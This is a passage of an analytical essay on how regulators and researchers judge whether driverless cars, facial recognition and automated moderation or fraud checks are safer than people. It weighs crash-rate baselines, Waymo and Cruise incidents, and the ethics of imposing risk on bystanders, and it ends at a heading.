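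GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative told delegates in March that the drafts relied more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests. The UN body also drew up a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. That text also avoids a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

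Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, had made the comparison with people more explicitly in 2017. It said authorities could not justify licensing automated vehicles unless the vehicles promised less harm than human driving, or "a positive balance of risks". It also said that, in an unavoidable accident, those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

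The protection for uninvolved people applies to how a car behaves in an emergency, so it does not control who bears the everyday risk. Suppose human drivers on a set of roads kill six vehicle occupants and four pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill one occupant and five pedestrians. Total deaths fall from ten to six, so the balance is positive, but pedestrians are worse off. The British draft goes further towards protecting them by directing manufacturers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". It does not specify how large an increase would be disproportionate.

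### Federal and state rules in the United States

No federal official approves a car's design before the car goes on sale in the United States. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards or obtains an exemption, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well software must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls, but usually only after a vehicle is on the road.

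Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave in traffic. The government has also been removing obstacles for manufacturers. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The SELF DRIVE Act, a draft bill before a House subcommittee in January 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

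States decide who may operate the cars, and some require much less than California does. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply to launch a commercial service. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. When the DMV widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, Waymo still needed the commission's approval to open in San Diego, CBS News reported.

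California's DMV used to approve an application if testing satisfied it that the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". Under its 2026 text, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must approve a complete application if satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The new wording allows for some risk, but the approval test attaches no figure to "unreasonable risk", so the DMV has to judge how much is too much. A company must tell local authorities in writing where and when it will operate, but the DMV does not need their consent.

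### Which driver, and on which roads

"As safe as a human driver" can mean different things depending on which drivers the average includes. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of the miles and crash once per million miles, while drunk, distracted and reckless drivers cover the other 10% and crash ten times per million miles. The average is 1.9 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that crashed 1.5 times per million miles would be safer than the average but would crash 50% more often than the careful drivers.

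The British draft tries to settle this by requiring any human data used for comparison to represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition for systems that keep a car in its lane. It would define a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Such drivers are hard to count, however, because crash records do not show who could have qualified.

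The department's evidence does not show that self-driving cars meet its standard. The department cites Waymo's research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. It accepts that this supports only the claim that current cars outperform an average driver, and adds that the findings concern one operator and may not hold for other companies or for Britain.

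A permit covers an operational design domain, the places, speeds, weather and hours in which the company intends the car to work. A company can choose a domain that suits its software, so a fair comparison needs human drivers on the same streets in the same conditions. A good safety record in one domain is also limited evidence of safety in another. California therefore requires a company to apply again before it adds a new type of road or raises a vehicle's maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

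### The company decides first

Before a regulator sees an application, the company has already decided that its car is ready. It usually does so through a safety case, which works roughly like this:

1. The company makes a general claim, for example that its cars pose no unreasonable risk in a certain city.
2. Engineers divide this into narrower claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night and stops safely if a sensor fails.
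3. For each claim, the company sets a standard that the car must meet.
4. Engineers gather evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads.
5. Managers decide whether the evidence is strong enough to remove the safety driver.

The company chooses its acceptable error rate in the third step. If it accepts one missed pedestrian per million simulated crossings, for instance, that choice will affect people on the street who may never learn of it. Waymo published its approach in 2023, so outsiders can at least examine it. But the company's own staff apply the criteria to each release.

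In California, the company sends the DMV a description of its safety case, including cybersecurity and the safety of the AI. It also certifies that it has tested the vehicles and "is satisfied" that they are safe for public roads. The DMV may ask for more information or consult outside experts, but it doesn't have to.

The required test miles are weak evidence of safety on their own. Even if a car completed all 50,000 driverless miles without injuring anyone, the regulator could conclude from the rule of three only that, with 95% confidence, it injures people less than once in about 16,700 miles. Human drivers in the United States cause a death roughly once in 80 million miles. The regulator must therefore rely heavily on the company's simulations and reasoning.

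There are good reasons to let the company make the case. Its engineers know the software best, and a written argument gives a regulator something specific to challenge. A serious crash can also ruin a robotaxi company, so its interests partly match those of pedestrians. But the company gains from launching early, and its own employees assemble the evidence. An independent reviewer with access to the underlying data would be a better safeguard than a signed certificate.

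Waymo's leaders expect that one of their cars will eventually be involved in a death. At a conference in October 2025, the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said of fatal crashes that at Waymo "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.' And we plan for them." A journalist asked her whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a Waymo robotaxi if robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall. "I think that society will," she replied, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that the hard part was getting society to hold companies to "a high enough bar on safety".

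Her answer was a prediction about public opinion, and it depended on the premise that total deaths had fallen. Reading it as indifference would be unfair, because any honest operator of a large fleet has to plan for a death. But her prediction does not mean that the pedestrians who might be killed have given the company permission. They could hold Waymo to a high standard only through public bodies, and those bodies have mostly not said what the standard is.

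### Cruise and the woman under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally good driving, but an attentive human driver would probably have realised she was under the car.

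Less than two months earlier, the utilities commission had voted to let Cruise charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not initially showing officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed that account.

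Cruise then recalled 950 cars. It estimated that, without new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The public learned of this estimate only after the failure had badly injured someone. The estimate was very uncertain, because Cruise's cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance was about 39% if the true rate was one in 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one in 100 million.

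General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. The California DMV's earlier suspension of Cruise's permits shows that a state can penalize a company heavily without ever stating an acceptable crash rate. The DMV objected both to how the car drove and to what the company told officials, so other companies learned little about how much harm it would tolerate from a more candid operator.

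### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 federal officials opened an investigation into Waymo after reports that its cars had not stopped for school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year by the end of November. Five of them came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

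The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined. In December it recalled about 3,000 vehicles to change their software, though a robotaxi recall can be just an over-the-air update. The district recorded more violations afterwards, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation, although nobody had reported an injury.

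Waymo's cars illegally passed 19 school buses in Austin in a few months. A person who did that could well lose their licence, but 19 is a very low rate for the number of trips Waymo made there. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether the law should treat every car running the same software as a separate driver. Counting miles makes sense for crash rates, but cars that share software also share its faults, so repeated violations after a fix are evidence about the whole fleet.

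The children crossing the road had no part in deciding how many violations were tolerable. The school district spoke for them but could only make requests. Waymo decided to keep driving, and federal officials let the cars stay on the road while they investigated.

### California's bar on freeway driving

In May 2026 several Waymo cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. Waymo paused its freeway service, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop this from happening again. Freeway rides began to resume in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

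In November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways from 11 November and announced the decision six days later. It cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo vehicles "into active construction zones" where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

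In this case the regulator was able to act before anyone was hurt because the legal test, an "imminent hazard", does not require a crash, and because the 2026 rules let it restrict driving on one type of road without suspending the whole permit. The case also shows that an average crash rate cannot settle every question about safety. Waymo can have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers and still pose an unusual danger to road crews, who rely on drivers to respect closures.

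Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). California's restriction will last until Waymo convinces the DMV that it has fixed the problem. The DMV has not publicly said how rare incursions must become, or how many miles Waymo must drive to prove it.

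## How a human baseline is measured

After a setback such as the freeway ban, Waymo can point out that its cars injure people far less often than human drivers do. That comparison requires a human baseline, which is the rate of error or harm when people do the same task. Driving has by far the best baseline data of the four fields because police have recorded crashes for decades, but the result still depends on several choices.

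### The choices behind a comparison

A researcher comparing a robotaxi with people has to:

1. define the task, such as driving a passenger car on city streets;
2. choose the people, who might be all drivers, sober drivers or professionals;
3. choose an outcome to count, such as a police report, an injury or a death;
4. find a measure of exposure, usually miles driven, to turn the counts into rates;
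5. match the conditions, so that both groups drive in similar places and at similar times.

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, uses US records for 2022 to show how much such choices change the human crash rate. All rates in the table are per million miles. The first two rows cover police-reported crashes, and the last two cover passenger vehicles in injury crashes on surface streets (roads other than freeways).

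| Choice | Lower human rate | Higher human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.86 crashes | 3.29 crashed vehicles |
| Roads | 3.43 on all roads | 4.10 on surface streets |
| Place | 1.76 nationally | 5.82 in San Francisco |
| Unreported crashes in San Francisco | 3.98 without an estimate | 5.82 with one |

The first row reflects a mistake that the team found in several published studies, which counted human crashes instead of the vehicles involved. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look 35% worse than human drivers if the human figure counted crashes, but 24% better if it counted vehicles.

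Place and time matter even more for deaths. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found a 7.5-fold difference between Memphis and Boston in how often cars were involved in fatal crashes. Weekend nights were 6.2 times as dangerous as weekday daytimes. Most of an apparent safety benefit can come from comparing cars driven in different conditions. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined a claim that cars with more automation crashed 43% less than cars with less automation. Adjusting for how much each group drove on freeways reduced the difference to 10%.

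The outcome chosen for comparison can also mislead. Towing can overstate the severity of robotaxi crashes, because a robotaxi with a broken sensor may need a tow when a person would have driven home. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counted 791 crashes in federal reports from all operators in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other party's was. Injuries and airbag deployments are less likely to mislead.

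Waymo's human baseline covers all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Waymo's own results

Waymo starts with police crash records for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then makes two adjustments that raise the human crash rate. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo in effect divides the recorded rate by 0.68. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because robotaxis spend a lot of time in busy areas. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports that this second adjustment raised the baseline by more than 30% after Waymo's commercial launch in San Francisco.

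*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied these methods to 56.7 million driverless miles. The largest reduction was at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Rates of injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists were also significantly lower, and none of the 11 crash types had a significantly higher rate.

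Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and include every crash, regardless of fault. The intervals in the table account for chance in Waymo's crash counts, but not for uncertainty in the human baseline.

| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,023 | About 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
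| Pedestrian, with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist, with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The real uncertainty is wider than these intervals because the baseline is also an estimate. Its correction for unreported crashes applies a national average to particular cities. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, and the reductions for pedestrians and cyclists would be about 89% and 80%. Some correction is still needed, because Scanlon and colleagues cite San Francisco hospital records in which 28% of severely injured pedestrians and 33% of severely injured cyclists had no police report.

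The comparison leaves out freeway driving, which California restricted in November. A freeway baseline has to be local too. Scanlon (2025) found that human injury crash rates on freeways ranged from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta.

### What other researchers found

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo had 64 crashes that they judged reportable in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of crashes with a nonfatal injury was 81% lower.

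Both approaches show Waymo with fewer injury crashes than human drivers, despite using very different baselines. In San Francisco, the institute's human rate was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo now uses 6.71. The institute included Oakland and other surrounding places and used uncorrected police reports. It still found that Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes there. The size of Waymo's advantage in a given city is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error in the baseline would eliminate that advantage.

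The institute had too few crashes to reach a conclusion about people outside the car. It counted one crash with a pedestrian (0.24 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69) and three with cyclists (1.19 times, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69). Those results are compatible with a large benefit or with more danger than human drivers pose. The strong evidence on pedestrians and cyclists therefore comes from Waymo's staff, although the company publishes the data others would need to repeat the calculation.

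The institute's work is not wholly separate from Waymo's either. It relied on the company's mileage figures, and two of its authors had helped Waymo employees and others write a checklist for such studies.

Empty cars complicate comparisons of injuries because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. About half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study involved an empty car. Jang found that empty cars explained about 42% of the gap between automated vehicles and human drivers in the share of crashes that injured someone. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, have also fallen by 82%. The problem hardly affects comparisons of pedestrian injuries, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as badly as an occupied one.

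None of this applies automatically to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early robotaxis in San Francisco with human-driven Uber cars and found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' and Cruise's was much higher. According to the Waymo team, only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis by late 2025.

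### What the miles reveal about deaths

The American road death rate in 2024 was 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 3.3 deaths over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would show only that the true rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million, barely under the national average.

A local baseline gives a different number. In 2022, passenger vehicles on surface streets were involved in fatal crashes at a rate of 24.2 per billion miles in the Phoenix area, 39.5 in San Francisco and 23.5 in Los Angeles. Applying those rates to Waymo's miles in each area, and the national rate of 18.0 to its miles in Austin and Atlanta, gives about 7.6 expected involvements. This number is higher partly because city streets differ from the national average and partly because a fatal collision between two cars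 counts as two involvements.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. Any fatal crashes would be among its roughly three crashes with a serious injury or death, except those for which it has not yet obtained a police report. If none of the three was fatal, chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the 7.6 expected at the human rate. If all three were fatal, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have three or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time.

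Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that a fleet with 90% fewer fatal crashes than the national baseline would need about 340 million miles to have a good chance of proving it. A fleet with 50% fewer would need about 1.45 billion. The drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the data do not yet show that the cars kill fewer pedestrians.

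### People matching faces

Facial recognition has no equivalent of miles driven, and human performance varies greatly depending on who is tested. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In another test, they did no better than students, and their years of experience made no difference.

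Forensic examiners match faces more accurately than students do. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues tested several groups on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. Each person's score was the chance that they would rate a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The median was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for forensic examiners. The best algorithm, from 2017, scored 0.96. Averaging its ratings with one examiner's produced a median score of 1.0, better than averaging two examiners' ratings.

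A supplier could therefore say that software from 2017 beat people by a wide or narrow margin, depending on which people it chose for the comparison. The examiners also had months to finish the test and could use their usual tools, whereas an officer beside a camera van may have seconds.

Live cameras are harder to compare with people, because nobody could memorise a watchlist of 10,000 faces and check a crowd against it. The realistic alternative to the camera is ordinary policing, in which officers look for a few people or stop someone who fits a description. A fair baseline would be the number of innocent people officers stop for each wanted person they find that way in the same streets, which tests on pairs of photographs cannot measure.

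### Moderators and fraud investigators

Moderation is harder still to compare, because people often disagree about the right answer. Björn Ross and colleagues asked people to judge tweets about refugees for *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2016). The raters' agreement was between 0.18 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Showing them Twitter's definition of hateful conduct did not make them more consistent. They were not professional moderators, who have detailed rules and training, but in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten.

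Suppose two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on only 82% of posts, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If a platform treats one reviewer's labels as the truth, a flawless classifier will seem wrong 10% of the time. Meta's precision figures depend on reviewers' labels in this way, although second opinions on some posts reduce the problem.

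Settling disagreements between raters by majority vote can instead overstate a classifier's performance. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues rescored a model that detects toxic comments against each rater's own stable opinion. Its score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on the same scale Phillips used for faces.

In fraud checks, the usual baseline is random selection, because it is easy to do and shows how common errors are among all claims. The Department for Work and Pensions judged its model for benefit advances this way, but an experienced caseworker should also beat random selection, so the result doesn't show that the model is better than staff. Amsterdam's pilot was more informative because the city compared its model with its own caseworkers.

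An agency cannot tell from past files whether a model is better than its caseworkers at picking out wrong claims, because it learns whether a claim was wrong only if someone investigates it. Suppose caseworkers investigated 1,000 claims last year and found errors in 300. A new model would also have picked 1,000 claims, but only 200 of them were among those the caseworkers investigated. The agency doesn't know whether the other 800 contained errors. To compare the two methods, it has to investigate every claim on both lists, preferably without telling investigators which list each claim came from, since they may look harder at a claim the model chose. It also has to investigate a random sample of the remaining claims to estimate how many errors both methods missed.

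### When the person works with the system

In many of these systems a person reviews the software's output, so the right thing to measure is the accuracy of the two together rather than either alone. White and colleagues tested this combination in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Software searched a passport database and listed the most similar faces, and participants decided whether the person they were looking for was among them. They were wrong more than half the time for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

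Reviewers can also lean towards the system's answer. For *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin told volunteers what a computer or another person had supposedly decided about a pair of faces. The volunteers rated faces as more alike when the earlier decision was "same person". They could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well, but they changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. The effect was about the same size whether they thought the decision came from a computer or a person.

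Whether people defer to computers more than to human experts is less certain. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person it concerned. This pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them wary.

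Adding a person does not reliably improve the result. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Phillips's pairing of an examiner with an algorithm succeeded, but the two judged the faces separately and the researchers averaged their ratings, whereas an officer who sees the alert first is no longer judging independently.

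### Standards for human baselines

Researchers have begun to set standards for these comparisons. RAVE, the checklist that Waymo and insurance institute staff helped to write, covers matters such as matching roads and reporting thresholds. Waymo says it is becoming an international standard. For AI models more generally, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm claims about how models compare with people. Their checklist covers recruiting participants, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

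Both checklists are advice to researchers, and a deployer can ignore them. To find out how well its officers review alerts, a police force would need to test them on some matches it knew to be wrong. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

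## Does doing better than people justify the risk?

Once a fair comparison shows that a system does less harm than people, its deployer can offer bystanders an argument that does not depend on their consent:

1. The system causes less expected harm than people doing the same job.
2. If the deployer does not use the system, those people will do the job.
3. Less expected harm is better for each person exposed to it.
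4. It is therefore permissible to deploy the system, and delay costs lives.

This argument is most common in debates about driving. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that everyone agrees self-driving cars must perform better than human drivers, but that inconsistent data make this hard to prove. American companies have to report crashes, but most do not disclose how far their cars have driven, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Nobody can calculate a crash rate for those companies, so they cannot yet show that their cars do better than people. Waymo does publish its mileage, and there is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Whether that is enough to justify the risk depends on the other steps in the argument.

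### The cost of waiting

The best-known version of the argument is in *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the American research organisation RAND. It used a computer model to compare road deaths under different policies for introducing automated cars. One policy let consumers use the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver. The others held the cars back until they were 75% or 90% safer.

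RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* covers 500 scenarios, which differed in how the cars were introduced, adopted and improved. Launching early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in every condition explored over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In some cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

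An invented example shows how much it can matter to allow automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers. In one region, human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and automated cars will do half the driving as soon as the law allows. If the region allows them when they are 10% safer, they save 50 lives a year. If experience on the road makes them 90% safer after ten years, they then save 450 a year, for a total of 10 × 50 + 20 × 450 = 9,500 lives over 30 years. If the region instead waits until the cars are 90% safer, and engineers need 20 years to achieve that without road experience, the cars save 10 × 450 = 4,500 lives over the same period, 5,000 fewer.

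Nine-tenths of the estimated deaths from waiting depend on the assumption that cars improve faster on public roads. If engineers could make them 90% safer in ten years through testing alone, waiting would lead to only 500 more deaths. If a public backlash against early crashes then kept the cars off the road for two of the later years, launching early would save 900 fewer lives than it would without the backlash, and so fewer than waiting. Liu, Wang and Vincent warn in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that an early launch could backfire in this way.

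Kalra and Groves made their projections in 2017, when no company ran a large driverless service. Waymo has since reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes, which passes their 75% mark, but its cars have not driven far enough to show how many deaths they prevent. Supporters of driverless cars now rely on results as well as projections. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon's *New York Times* article that compares the situation to a medical trial. Researchers end a trial early if a treatment works so well that continuing to give other patients a placebo would be unethical, and the neurosurgeon sees a similar duty to expand the use of driverless cars quickly.

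The comparison is persuasive about the size of the benefit. But pedestrians cannot refuse a robotaxi the way patients can refuse a treatment after the trial ends, so it matters more to them whether the benefit reaches everyone.

### When some people become less safe

A lower total does not guarantee a lower risk for each person. The table gives invented figures for a city of a million people before and after driverless cars replace all human drivers.

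| Group | People | Injured each year by human drivers | Injured each year by driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 10,000 | 20 (1 in 500) | 40 (1 in 250) |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 980 (about 1 in 1,010) | 460 (about 1 in 2,150) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

Suppose a company's self-driving cars halve injuries in a city but double the risk to wheelchair users, perhaps because the software often misjudges how a wheelchair will move. The company can truthfully tell the city that its cars are twice as safe as human drivers overall, but this isn't true for wheelchair users.

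A small trial of normal length would probably miss the problem, because injuries to wheelchair users would be too rare to show a difference between the fleet and human drivers. If the fleet did 1% of the city's driving, it would injure a wheelchair user about once every two and a half years, while human drivers covering the same distance would do so about once every five years.

The company might reply that the city should not give up such a large benefit to prevent 20 injuries. Keeping the cars off the road for three months while engineers fixed the software would spare about five wheelchair users but lead to about 130 injuries among other people. That is a serious reason not to ban the cars outright, but the city has other options, such as requiring them to slow down whenever they detect a wheelchair. Unless the company has tried such measures, it cannot claim that protecting everyone else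 requires the extra injuries to wheelchair users.

Averages can also hide differences between places. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study, Waymo crashed less often than human drivers overall but more often in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin accounted for only part of the mileage, so the difference could be due to chance. Even so, pedestrians in Austin have reason to ask for the local figure.

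### The choice of alternative

A robotaxi does not always replace a human driver. In a hypothetical city, 100 robotaxi trips replace 60 trips in cars driven by people and 25 bus rides, and the other 15 would not have happened at all. A trip with a human driver poses one unit of risk to bystanders, and a bus ride poses 0.1 units per passenger. Without robotaxis, the total risk would be 60 + 2.5 = 62.5 units. With robotaxis that are 10% safer than human drivers, the total would be 90, so the streets would become more dangerous. With robotaxis that are 80% safer, it would be 20. The robotaxis have to be at least 37.5% safer than human drivers to leave bystanders no worse off, and the miles they drive empty would raise that threshold.

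The argument also uses today's human driving as a fixed baseline, but a city could lower speed limits, build safer crossings or run more buses, and a human driver in a new car may have automatic emergency braking. Some people object to cars whoever is driving. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* estimates that half of the "urbanist community", people who campaign for less car-dependent cities, are sceptical of anything involving cars.

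Defenders of robotaxis can fairly reply that an alternative has to be realistic. The best human drivers are safer than average, but there are not enough of them to drive every taxi, and a tram line can't save lives if nobody will pay to build it. Better buses and safer robotaxis can also coexist. However, which alternatives are realistic depends on who is choosing. A robotaxi company may reasonably compare its cars with the taxis they would replace, but a city should also consider other ways to make its streets safer, such as lowering speed limits, which the company cannot do.

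Live facial recognition fits the argument worst, because it does not replace an equivalent human practice. If officers in a district wrongly stop 200 people a year and a new camera leads them to wrongly stop another ten, the total rises to 210, even if the software is much better than an officer at recognising faces. The total would fall only if the police made fewer stops that did not rely on the camera.

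A police force could try to show that the cameras reduce wrongful stops overall by counting wrongful stops of every kind before and after it introduces them. Otherwise it has to defend the cameras by what they achieve, such as finding a wanted rapist. That may be a good defence, but innocent people then bear a new risk for other people's benefit, whereas a safer car reduces a risk they already face. Software that searches private photos for child abuse also exposes innocent people to a new risk, since nobody used to look through every family's albums.

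### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas a whole fleet can make the same mistake. If 3,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of causing an injury in a year, they will injure about 30 people, and in 95 years out of 100 the number will be between 19 and 41. If 3,000 cars share a 1% chance each year of a software fault that makes every one of them injure someone, the expected number of injuries is still 30, but in most years there are none, and in one year out of a hundred there are 3,000. The two cases are equal under the argument from expected harm, but not for a hospital or under British safety regulation, which has a separate benchmark for accidents that kill many people at once.

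Real faults are seldom so extreme, but they do affect many cars at once. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes many Waymo cars blocking streets at the same time during a power cut. A city's human drivers probably wouldn't all stop in the same way.

Waymo can reply that a fleet can also share a correction, since it can send new software to every car, whereas nobody can retrain 3,000 people overnight. This is an advantage of automation if the correction works. Waymo said it had finished installing a fix for passing stopped school buses by 17 November 2025. A year later, federal regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 of its vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). They are asking whether the fix worked, because most of the reported incidents happened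 after the installation date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Facial recognition can make the same error about the same person again and again. Someone who looks like a wanted man may trigger an alert every time he passes a camera, for as long as the wanted man's photograph stays on the watchlist. By contrast, if one officer mistakes him for the suspect, the next may not. A low false positive rate across the whole crowd therefore does little to help him.

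### A setting and a lapse

A company that makes self-driving cars decides in advance how fast they pass a school and how much room they leave beside a bicycle. It can estimate how many injuries each setting will cause, and it applies its choice to every journey. Some people think this makes the resulting harm worse than the same harm caused by a driver who glanced at her phone and had not decided beforehand to accept that risk.

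The reply is that societies make such choices all the time. A government that sets a speed limit or allows 17-year-olds to drive can predict that more people will die than under a stricter rule. The cyclist's broken leg is also no worse if a software setting led to it. And if the law punished companies for estimating harm in advance, they would have a reason not to make those estimates.

That reply counts against the idea that chosen harm must always be rarer than accidental harm. But a company that chose its settings in advance had time to consider safer ones, so it owes the injured person an explanation that a distracted driver could not give. For example, it should be able to explain why it chose 17 miles per hour and not 12. Waymo faced this question in practice in January 2026.

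### The child in Santa Monica

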